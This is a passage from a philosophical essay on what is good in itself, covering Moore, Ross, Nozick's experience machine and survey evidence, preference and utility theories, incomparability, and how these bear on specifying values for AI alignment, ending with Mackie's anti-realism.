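To show this, he imagines a universe containing only one person, who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, although none of it exists. He thinks this universe would be much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real. Moore tries to exclude two explanations that have nothing to do with knowledge. The first is that false beliefs usually lead to disappointment, but this illusion is complete and never ends. The second is that the real universe contains additional goods, namely the scenery and the people. To exclude this, he compares someone who believes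 in real objects with someone who merely imagines them while, unknown to her, they exist. He still thinks the believer is better off, although the objects exist in both cases.

He adds a case about affection. Suppose the retired nurse loves the wit in letters she thinks her friend wrote. The friend's sister wrote them, but the friend happens to be witty in exactly the same way. Both women exist, and the nurse's feelings suit the friend perfectly, yet something seems wrong. If so, part of what she values in friendship is that her affection responds to the qualities her friend actually has.

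### Ross's two worlds and Frankena's list

W. D. Ross, who taught philosophy at Oxford, treated knowledge as a separate good in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He asks readers to compare two states of the universe with equal virtue and pleasure, in which pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same extent. People in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better, and Ross thought nobody could doubt that this state is better.

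The comparison avoids the trouble with Moore's isolated pleasure, because the people in both worlds lead recognisable lives. It also holds pleasure equal, so if one world is better, pleasure isn't the only final good. But it can't persuade someone who thinks the two worlds are equally good.

Ross concluded that only four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice in the sense of pleasure going to the virtuous. He couldn't find any good that wasn't one of these or a combination of them. He didn't list friendship separately because he analysed mutual love as a blend of each person's good disposition towards the other, their knowledge of each other's character, and the pleasure that comes from both. If a whole can be worth more than its parts, as Moore thought, friendship could still be worth more than these three ingredients separately.

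Ross also ranked his goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. He put pleasure last and virtue first, calling virtue "infinitely" better than knowledge or pleasure. He valued knowledge more the more general it was, so a theorem about all prime numbers would count for more than a fact about one of them.

Ross changed some of these views in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). He replaced knowledge on his list with intellectual and aesthetic activities, and he now held that pleasure was good in a different way from virtue. He thought that virtue deserves admiration, while we can rightly take satisfaction in another person's innocent pleasure. He didn't think we could rightly take satisfaction in our own, which led him to the strange view that a person's own pleasure is not good from that person's point of view.

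The American philosopher William Frankena gave a much longer list of candidates in the second edition of his *Ethics* (1973). It includes life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure, happiness and contentment; truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom; beauty and aesthetic experience; virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; just distribution; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and good reputation.

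Some of these may be on the list only because they are useful, and Moore would have removed freedom, and perhaps peace, for that reason. Others overlap, since knowledge already involves truth and aesthetic experience usually involves beauty. The number of items depends partly on how one counts. The full list takes only a few lines to write, but like "maximise pleasure" it is short only because readers already know what its words mean.

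### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick gave the case against hedonism its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists have built a machine that can give you any experience you want. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to worry about them. While inside, you wouldn't know that you were in the tank.

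Suppose the machine offers the nurse a lifetime of seeming to prove great theorems and to share them with delighted friends. The argument against hedonism then runs:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the best balance of pleasure over pain is the best life for the nurse, whatever causes the feelings.
2. Life in the machine would have a better balance than any real life open to her.
3. So if hedonism is true, she would be better off in the machine.
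4. She would not be better off in the machine.
5. So hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true by stipulation. Almost all of the dispute is over the claim that she would not be better off. The usual support for this claim is that most people would refuse to plug in. Their refusal supports it only if they refuse because they value something besides experience, and if what people value on reflection is good evidence of what is good for them.

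Nozick thought people refuse to plug into the experience machine because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the target of the argument "mental statism", which is broader than hedonism because it includes theories on which experiences other than pleasure matter.

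### What people choose

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in a machine. The vignette, partly reproduced in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022), includes an apology: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay and forget the conversation, or return to their real life. He told one group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real lives. In a further version he said only that real life was not at all like the life they knew.

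Nobody in De Brigard's study answered Nozick's original question. Dan Weijers asked it of first-year students in New Zealand in August 2012 and reported the results in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He also reports a 2011 survey in which Basil Smith asked a more varied sample from two countries a version of De Brigard's question.

| Who asked | Situation | Share favouring the machine |
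|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's offer to someone living in reality | 16% (13 of 79) |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; prison outside | 88% (21 of 24) |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; riches in Monaco outside | 50% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; told nothing about outside | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine; a very different life outside | 59% |
| Smith | Already in the machine; a new start outside | 71% |

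De Brigard explained his results by *status quo bias*, which Weijers defines as an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, their refusal doesn't show that they value reality. The Monaco group is the best evidence for this explanation, because half chose to stay even though leaving offered both greater pleasure and contact with reality. The prison group is weaker evidence, because a pluralist can value reality and still think it isn't worth a prison sentence.

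But status quo bias doesn't explain everything either. If it did, about as many people should stay in a familiar machine as in a familiar reality. In Weijers's survey, 84% stayed in reality, while only 46% of the students De Brigard told nothing about the outside stayed in the machine. The other 54% gave up a familiar life for an unknown one that nobody had promised would be more pleasant. This is only suggestive, because some may have hoped that it would be, and the surveys used different students. But both familiarity and reality seem to influence people.

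Smith also suggested that some people stay in the machine because leaving means losing everyone they know, and wanting to keep your relationships isn't obviously a bias. Weijers followed this up in a later survey, *Experience machine experiments*, and reported that relationships matter a lot to people's choices. This weakens the charge of irrationality, but people who stay with simulated friends seem to value the experience of friendship without the real friendship that Moore and Nozick cared about.

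Weijers tried to remove the influence of self-interest and the status quo by asking about a stranger named Boris. In a 2011 version, 48% of 93 students thought Boris should connect to a machine. Among 124 other students, who read that he had already spent half his life in one without knowing it, 60% thought he should. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both figures are far above the 16% who would plug in themselves, so asking about a stranger may change more answers than removing the status quo does. Weijers concluded that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters.

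People's answers also depend on how the experience is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter a machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk to his earlier explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. Second Life is a weak parallel, though, because its users can form friendships with real people there, even though the setting is virtual.

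These findings make it unsafe to infer from people's refusal that they value reality, so the claim that the nurse would be worse off needs other support. They don't show that she would be better off. Pluralists also need less than Nozick's argument is usually taken to provide, because someone can think that reality has some final value and still plug in if the machine offers enough pleasure to outweigh it. Counting who plugs in shows which consideration people found stronger, but not whether they gave the other any weight. Ross's comparison is a better test of that because pleasure is equal on both sides. The closest of these experiments to it is the version in which De Brigard told students nothing about the outside.

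Professional philosophers mostly side with Nozick. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and about 13% said they would. On well-being, a little over half favoured an "objective list", the view that certain things make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. About a fifth favoured the satisfaction of desires, and a little over a tenth favoured hedonism.

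Philosophers have practice in accepting stipulations such as "you won't know you are in the tank", which is a reason to treat their survey answers as expert opinion. But most of them learned about the machine as a refutation of hedonism, and like everyone else, they have real lives they would lose by entering. The survey also asked whether they *would* enter, which someone could answer by thinking of her children rather than her own good.

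### What hedonists can still say

A hedonist can explain why knowledge seems good in itself without agreeing that it is. True beliefs usually help people get what they enjoy, and deception usually ends badly. After a lifetime of this, people want the truth even when a philosopher stipulates that it won't affect their happiness. Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism against Nozick along these lines in 2000. On this account, Ross's stipulation of equal pleasure fails because readers accept it in words but still react as experience has trained them to.

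Pluralists reply that this explains how people came to value knowledge, but not whether they are right to. A similar story could explain the hedonist's own conviction, since people who sought pleasure and avoided pain mostly did well by it. Hedonists can fairly answer that someone with a toothache doesn't seem to need a history of rewards to see that it is bad, while the value of understanding number theory is much less obvious from the experience itself. I wouldn't rest the case for knowledge on intuition alone. But the toothache shows only that pleasure and pain matter in themselves, not that nothing else does.

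Hedonists also object that a list of goods doesn't explain why its items belong on it. They think Frankena should be able to say why he includes adventure but not, say, tidiness, and that "it seems good in itself" explains little. Pluralists can reply that hedonism is also a list, with one item, and that no hedonist explains why pleasure is good by appealing to something further, since Hume's questioner has to stop asking why at some point. Taking one good as basic still has an advantage over taking fifteen if that one accounts for everything the others did, but the two sides disagree about whether pleasure does.

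Some pluralists look for what the items share. They may say, for example, that knowledge, friendship and achievement all develop human abilities. A hedonist can then ask why developing abilities isn't the only final good, which would be monism again. Moore argued that even if all valuable wholes share a property, it doesn't follow that they are valuable only because of it. He suggested considering that property in isolation. If developing an ability for pointless cruelty is worth nothing, then development is at most an ingredient of what is good about friendship.

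The hardest objection to answer is that plural goods need weights. Sidgwick had asked for a way to compare truth with beauty and pain, and the lists don't provide one. Ross's ranking is a partial answer, but taken literally it means that a slight improvement in one person's motives outweighs any amount of other people's pleasure, which is as hard to believe as Mill's claim about quantity. Most pluralists instead judge each case separately. The nurse didn't need a scale to know that her sick friend mattered more than the lecture, or that a friend with a mild cold would not have.

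Hedonists can fairly object that this is no help in a hard case, but their own sum also depended on guesses about intensity. Pluralists must guess more, because they compare across kinds of good as well as within them, and some think certain goods are incommensurable, with no exchange rate between them. If the nurse's choices are consistent enough, an observer could use them to work out how many hours of number theory she would give up for an evening with a friend. That would show only how she weighs the two goods, and she might still wonder whether her weighting was right.

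## Value as what people prefer, from 1926

In *General Theory of Value* (1926), the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry answered the Euthyphro question by arguing that anything gains value when someone takes an interest in it, just as anything becomes a target when someone aims at it. By "interest" he meant any way of being for or against something, from an instinct to a considered purpose. He wrote that the silence of the desert has no value until a traveller finds it lonely and terrifying. On this view, Moore's beautiful world that nobody will ever see has no value in itself, although a reader who wants it to exist gives it some.

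Perry kept Hume's idea that value comes from feeling and desire but dropped the good judges. A drunk's interest in another bottle makes the bottle valuable, just as the retired nurse's interest in number theory makes proofs valuable. One can still be worth more than the other. Perry compared them by the intensity of the interest, the object's place in a person's order of preference, and the number of interests it satisfies. But on his view, even an interest that rests on a mistake confers value. Later philosophers wanted to allow that people are mistaken about value more often than Perry's view implies, so they turned to what people would want if they knew more.

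### Wants with better information

The American philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse, while water would help. Railton imagines a version of him, Lonnie-Plus, with full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances, who makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want water, and Railton thinks this is what it means for water to be good for Lonnie.

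Railton uses "want" twice deliberately. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a doctor, since he already knows anything a doctor could tell him, but he would want Lonnie to look for one. Railton called his view a form of realism because Lonnie can be wrong about his own good. In this report's terms, though, the view makes Lonnie's good depend on an idealised preference.

David Lewis gave a different account of error in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). An addict may desire a drug and wish he didn't, so Lewis identified valuing something with *desiring to desire* it. A thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as we can, including what it would be like to live with it. The definition leaves open how widely people agree, so something could be a value for one group and not for another if they would end up with different second-order desires. If people had been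 disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze (Lewis's examples), those would seem to have been values. Lewis considered avoiding this by tying the definition to the dispositions we actually have, but thought the worry would remain and only be harder to state.

### Four awkward preferences

Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to switch on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from switching the radios on. Perry's theory seems to imply that it has some value for every radio to be on, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that a bare urge isn't an interest, because wanting something involves finding it attractive. But if "finding it attractive" means that it seems good, then the theory explains goodness by desire and desire by goodness. Lewis can reply instead that the man probably doesn't desire to have the urge.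 That excludes the radios in Quinn's case. But if the man also had a bare urge to keep the first one, the radios would pass Lewis's test without seeming any more valuable.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a fee and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls suggests first looking for another explanation, such as that the man fears people and counts grass to avoid them. If there isn't one, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Hedonists have to accept this too, since he enjoys it. Anyone who thinks the nurse's number theory is worth more than counting grass will find it harder to accept, because both people could be well informed and content. A preference theorist might return to Mill's test and say that most people who understood both lives would prefer hers, but that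 gives the man no reason to stop counting.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want her to recover. You never see her again, and years later she is cured. If satisfying your desires makes your life go better, then her cure made your life better, even though you never heard of it. Perry can still say that the cure is good, because he doesn't have to say that it is good for you. A theory of what is good for a person needs a restriction, and the usual one counts only desires about one's own life. It is hard to say which desires those are. The nurse may want her daughter to flourish, and this seems to be partly a desire about her daughter and partly about how her own life as a parent turns out.

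Deprivation raises a more serious difficulty. Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they can't have to the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. Amartya Sen wrote of landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. If a girl grows up where no school admits girls and never wants an education, then on Perry's theory her lack of schooling frustrates no interest in learning. Railton can reply that a fully informed version of her would want her to want an education.

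Railton's reply works if deprivation limited what she knew. But deprivation may also have shaped her so that she would still want her own life even if she knew vividly what other lives were like. A preference theorist could discount her preference because of its history, but every preference has a history. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to care about music has also adapted to what is possible for her, and few people would call her love of music a distortion. Choosing which adaptations to discount seems to require a view about what is good that doesn't come from preferences.

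Surveys find that people's preferences vary with what they have. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. They may have adjusted their wants to their circumstances. But they may also understand the value of health or happiness better because they have it, or they may have it because they always cared about it more.

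### What idealisation costs

Idealisation helps in the milk case because Lonnie wants milk only as a means to feeling better, and he would change his mind himself if he learned the facts. It is less clear why we should defer to a better-informed self about what someone wants for its own sake. A vivid enough awareness of digestion might put a person off eating with friends, but it doesn't follow that dinner with friends is bad. A realist can say that the informed self's wants count because information helps people recognise what is valuable. A preference theorist who denies that the informed self is recognising anything has to explain why its wants should override the actual person's.

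The informed self may also be impossible. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could know at first hand what every possible life is like, because some lives depend on ignorance of the others. An Amish person's experience, for example, might depend partly on never having known the alternatives, so someone who had already lived as a city banker couldn't have it. If the informed self has to sample lives one after another, its final preference may depend on the order, and then there may be no single fact about what the nurse would want.

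Idealisation also takes preferences further from the evidence. An observer can watch Lonnie order milk, but nobody has met Lonnie-Plus.

### When numbers can represent preferences

In the same year as Perry's book, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote *Truth and Probability*, which showed how to derive numbers for a person's desires from the bets they would accept. The best-known theorem of this kind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns *lotteries*, which give outcomes with fixed probabilities. Write L ≽ M when a person thinks L at least as good as M, L ≻ M when they strictly prefer L, and *p*L + (1 − *p*)N for a lottery with a chance *p* of L and otherwise N. In their modern form, the axioms are:

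1. *Completeness.* For any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. *Continuity.* If L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability *p* between 0 and 1 at which the person is indifferent between M and *p*L + (1 − *p*)N.
4. *Independence.* L ≽ M exactly when *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N, for every N and every *p* above 0.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when, for some utility function *u*, the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences determine *u* except for its zero and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different numbers.

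To find the numbers, suppose the nurse's best possible evening is finishing a proof, her worst is a migraine, and an evening with a friend comes in between. The proof gets a utility of 1 and the migraine gets 0. If she is indifferent between the evening with her friend and a gamble with a 70% chance of the proof and a 30% chance of the migraine, the evening with her friend has a utility of 0.7.

The 0.7 describes which gambles she would accept and need not measure how much she enjoys anything, although it looks like the measure Edgeworth wanted. If she hated taking risks, she might insist on a 90% chance of the proof, and her friend's company would then have a utility of 0.9 without being any more enjoyable. The number also doesn't explain her preference, since the evening has that utility only because of what she would choose. So the theorem is compatible with either answer to the Euthyphro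 question.

People violate the axioms. Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many would take a certain million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each option, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance. No utility function fits both choices. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are irrational or the axiom is too strict.

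### A short rule with no utility function

Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a utility function exists when there are finitely many outcomes, because we can number the outcomes from worst to best. They don't guarantee this when there are infinitely many. The standard counterexample, which Gérard Debreu gave in 1954, has the same structure as Mill's view if we take "any quantity" literally.

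Let a life be a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the amount of higher pleasure, *y* is the amount of lower pleasure, and both are real numbers from 0 to 1. The *lexicographic* ranking compares *x* first and uses *y* only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. This ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose it has a utility function *u*.

1. For every *x*, the life (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0). There is a rational number between any two different real numbers. Choose one between these two and call it *r*(*x*).
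2. If *x′* is greater than *x*, then (*x′*, 0) is better than (*x*, 1), because *x* is compared first. Therefore

$$r(x') > u(x',0) > u(x,1) > r(x)$$

3. So every *x* gets a different rational number. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so this is impossible, and *u* doesn't exist.

The ranking is still very simple. The Python command `sorted(lives, reverse=True)` puts any finite list of such pairs in this order, because Python compares pairs by their first entries and uses the second entries to break ties. A ranking can therefore have a short description even if no utility function represents it. The reverse is also possible, since a patternless ranking of a million outcomes has a utility function but no short description.

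The proof matters less for actual lives than it seems to. If pleasure comes in whole minutes, a century contains fewer than 53 million of them, so the utility function 100,000,000*x* + *y* can represent the ranking. But Mill's difficulty returns when outcomes are uncertain. If *any* chance of one more minute of number theory outweighs a certain fifty years of good dinners, no probability makes the two options equally good, and the preference violates continuity. Ross's claim that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure leads to the same problem.

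### Goods that no scale ranks

Completeness is the axiom that pluralists have most reason to reject. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some ultimate values conflict and share no common measure. His claim was about the values themselves, so on his view more knowledge would not show how much equality makes up for a given loss of liberty.

One argument for incompleteness uses a small improvement to one option. Suppose that at eighteen the nurse could have trained as a nurse or as a mathematician, and that neither career seemed better. If they were equal, an extra £100 a year for nursing would have made nursing better than mathematics, by transitivity. Yet the extra £100 probably wouldn't have made nursing better. So neither career was better and they weren't equal, which completeness rules out.

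Ruth Chang, an American philosopher, thinks such options are still comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad artist. She then imagines him improving by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The small-steps argument is open to doubt, since similar reasoning seems to show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed. But parity, like Berlin's view, would rule out a single utility function, because one real number can only be greater than, less than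 or equal to another.

A defender of completeness can say that the nurse didn't know which career was better. This would explain why £100 made no difference, since a small bonus rarely settles a choice when someone is very unsure. Defenders can also point out that incomplete preferences can lead to losses. If she swaps the better-paid nursing job for mathematics, and then mathematics for the original nursing job, neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up £100 a year worse off. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down. Numbers can also represent incomplete preferences if we use several utility functions and count one outcome as better only when it scores higher on all of them.

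Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, applied the point to *AI alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. His paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* starts from proofs by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several conditions that most people find compelling. The simplest proof produces a cycle. This version uses invented numbers, where 100 represents an excellent life and 3 represents a life barely worth living.

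| Population | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | |
| The same 1,000 at 101, plus a million people at 1 | Everyone already there gains, and the new lives are worth living |
| 1,001,000 people at 2 | With enough people at the bottom, equality at a slightly higher level makes up for the loss at the top |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | Everyone is better off, so this is strictly better |

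The last population is therefore better than the first. But Arrhenius's remaining condition is that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population meets that description, it is also at least as good as the last, which makes the ranking circular.

Eckersley suggests giving up completeness. He proves that at least two of the comparisons must then be left undecided. If only the last one were undecided, the other three would together imply that the million poor lives are better, which would decide it. He adds that learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't avoid the theorem if the resulting ranking is still complete.

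One can accept the theorem without accepting incomparability. Someone who cares only about total happiness will reject the last condition and keep a complete ranking, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into powerful systems while people disagree about it. He concedes that a system that leaves some comparisons undecided needs another way to decide what to do, and that all the candidates are imperfect, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random.

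Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, extends the problem of action in a criticism of any specification of values that stops changing once a system is in use. A designer can keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on some objective and better on none. But the system must still pick one of the remaining options. Spizzirri argues that it must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. He thinks choosing arbitrarily gives up any basis for claiming that the system follows human values.

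That last step seems too quick. The nurse had to choose a career too, and if neither was better, picking one didn't betray her values. Only picking something worse than both would have been a mistake. Spizzirri also relies on Berlin's disputed view of incommensurability, and he grants that his argument doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

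Economists often infer preferences from choices, on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. Since people also make mistakes, an observer has to work out both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even by preferring simpler explanations.

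They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, meaning what they would do in every situation, then an explanation is any pair for which *p*(R) = π. The nurse's evenings with her textbook have at least these explanations:

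| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To understand number theory, among other things | She mostly does what gets her what she wants |
| The exact opposite of all that | She mostly does what defeats her own wants |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of actions, whatever she wants |
| To do, at each moment, precisely what she in fact does | She always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward |

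All four predict everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with the planner that ignores rewards and follows the list. An observer who tries to help her without further assumptions can't rule out serious mistakes, because for any plan, some possible reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst case.

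The natural response is that the strange explanations are contrived and that we should prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong test this with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Any explanation (*p*, R) determines the behaviour, since a short program can apply *p* to R. A second short program can turn the behaviour into the explanation in which she wants nothing and follows a list. So for some small constant *c*, and every explanation that fits,

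$$K(\text{list},\, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The explanation that she wants nothing is thus within *c* bits of the simplest one, and so is the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does. The backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one to her wants and one to her planner. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short.

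They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the others. It would have to specify every bias and its size. For example, seeing irrelevant digits influences how much people will pay, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which of Allais's choices were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. The result holds without the conjecture, because simplicity couldn't single out the sensible explanation even if it were as simple as the rest.

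Still, people infer one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which we didn't get from observed behaviour alone. Their theorem doesn't cover evidence from the brain, so studying how the nurse's brain produces her choices might rule out the fixed list. But the theorem is a problem for Railton's theory, which relies on removing a person's errors to find their idealised preferences. An observer who has only the person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't tell which parts of the behaviour are errors.

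### What people say they would choose

Economists who ask people about their preferences rely on such assumptions, chiefly that people mean what they say. If they do, surveys can test whether people want only happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 Americans pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six hours.

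On average, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. The mismatches mostly went one way. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but said they would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among Cornell students who saw a difference in happiness, the figures were 23% and 1%. When the students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier following their interests but chose the practical career. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment is at stake, and only 5% of the answers conflicted.

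These results count against the argument that pleasure is the only good because it is all people ultimately want. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to predict choices even after the researchers accounted for the person's own happiness. But own happiness was by far the best single predictor, so a rule based on it alone would get most of these choices right. The choices were also hypothetical. A related study looked at real choices, those of medical students about which hospitals they wanted to train in. In its introduction to an interview with one of that study's researchers, Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn’t Everything* reports that people often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for other things they care about.

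Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, measured how much 113 aspects of a person's life matter. They drew the aspects from work in philosophy, psychology and economics, and asked 4,608 Americans to choose between options that differed in two to six of them. They then gave each aspect a weight. A weight of 0.46 means that changing an aspect from "much higher" under the first option to "much higher" under the second moves the answer, on average, 46% of the way from strongly preferring the first to strongly preferring the second.

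| Aspect of life | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 |
| Your health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
| Sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Knowledge, skills and access to information | 0.22 |
| Amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 |
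| How much beauty you experience | 0.11 |
| Your social status | −0.06 |
| Your power over other people | −0.09 |

Knowledge and pleasure come out about equal, with a gap within the margin of error. This fits Ross's view better than Bentham's, but it is weak evidence that knowledge has final value, because knowledge and skills are also useful. "Much higher" may also mean a bigger change for health than for beauty. The main analysis adds the aspects together, which leaves out any organic unities of the kind Moore described.

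The negative weights for status and power are suspicious, because other research suggests that people care a lot about status. The researchers think respondents may have reported the preferences they wish they had. This would be a flaw in the data on Perry's view, but on Lewis's it would bring the survey closer to measuring what people value. Even so, nobody asked the respondents to imagine each option as fully as they could.

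Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million such choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects. Family well-being, financial security and health again had the highest weights, and the researchers suggest that theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. Preferences differed widely between individuals but not between demographic groups. If value depends on preference, a single list of average weights may describe few people's values well.

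AI developers collect preferences on a larger scale and with less detail. Usually, people compare two responses from a language model, and the developers train a second model to score responses, with higher scores for the ones people prefer. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how they treated values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

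These percentages probably overstate how common the approach is in the whole field. Smart and colleagues found their sample by following citations from four papers chosen for their influence. Those four mostly concern learning from human feedback, so a large share of the sample was bound to use preferences. The sample also ends in 2024. The readers who classified the papers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 54% of the time, little better than chance, on whether it was monist or pluralist.

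Smart and colleagues also claim that optimising for preferences commits researchers to monism, but a utility function can count knowledge, friendship and pleasure as separate final goods and give each its own weight. Giving every response a single number does assume that any two responses can be ranked, even when one is kinder and the other more honest, and Berlin and Chang would deny that.

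## Whether values are discovered or constructed, from 1977

J. L. Mackie opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with the sentence "There are no objective values." Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, accepted that people value things and often agree about what to value, but he denied that anything apart from their valuing makes those things worth having. He had two main arguments.

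The *argument from relativity* starts from the differences between the moral codes of different societies and periods. Disagreement alone proves little, since scientists also disagree about matters of fact, usually because their evidence is incomplete. Mackie thought that moral disagreement comes instead from people's different ways of life. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than having adopted monogamy because they saw that it was right. If their way of life explains their approval, we don't need to suppose that they have detected an objective value, or that people elsewhere have missed it.

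Realists can reply that societies share basic principles, such as promoting the general happiness, and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie thought this misdescribes how people judge, because they usually react to an act directly rather than deriving its wrongness from a principle. Still, the argument from disagreement is weaker for some values than for others. Cultures disagree about monogamy and honour, but it would be hard to find one whose members see nothing bad in their own agony.

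Mackie's *argument from queerness* is that objective values would be unlike anything else in nature. He thought that anyone who knew of such a value would thereby know what to do and feel moved to do it. Learning the boiling point of water, by contrast, has neither effect by itself. We would also need a special faculty to detect these values, since we cannot see or measure them. And realists say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, but Mackie asked what feature of the world this "because" could refer to.

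Many realists reject the claim about motivation. During a depression, the retired nurse could still believe that understanding number theory is worthwhile and feel no desire to pursue it. On their view, an objective value only has to give people a reason to act, whether or not they care about it. Evidence seems to have a similar authority over belief, because a valid proof gives the nurse a reason to accept a theorem even if she hoped it was false. Strangeness alone also doesn't show that something doesn't exist. Physicists accept strange things when they need them to explain their observations, so Mackie's argument is only as strong as the claim that nothing requires us to accept objective values.

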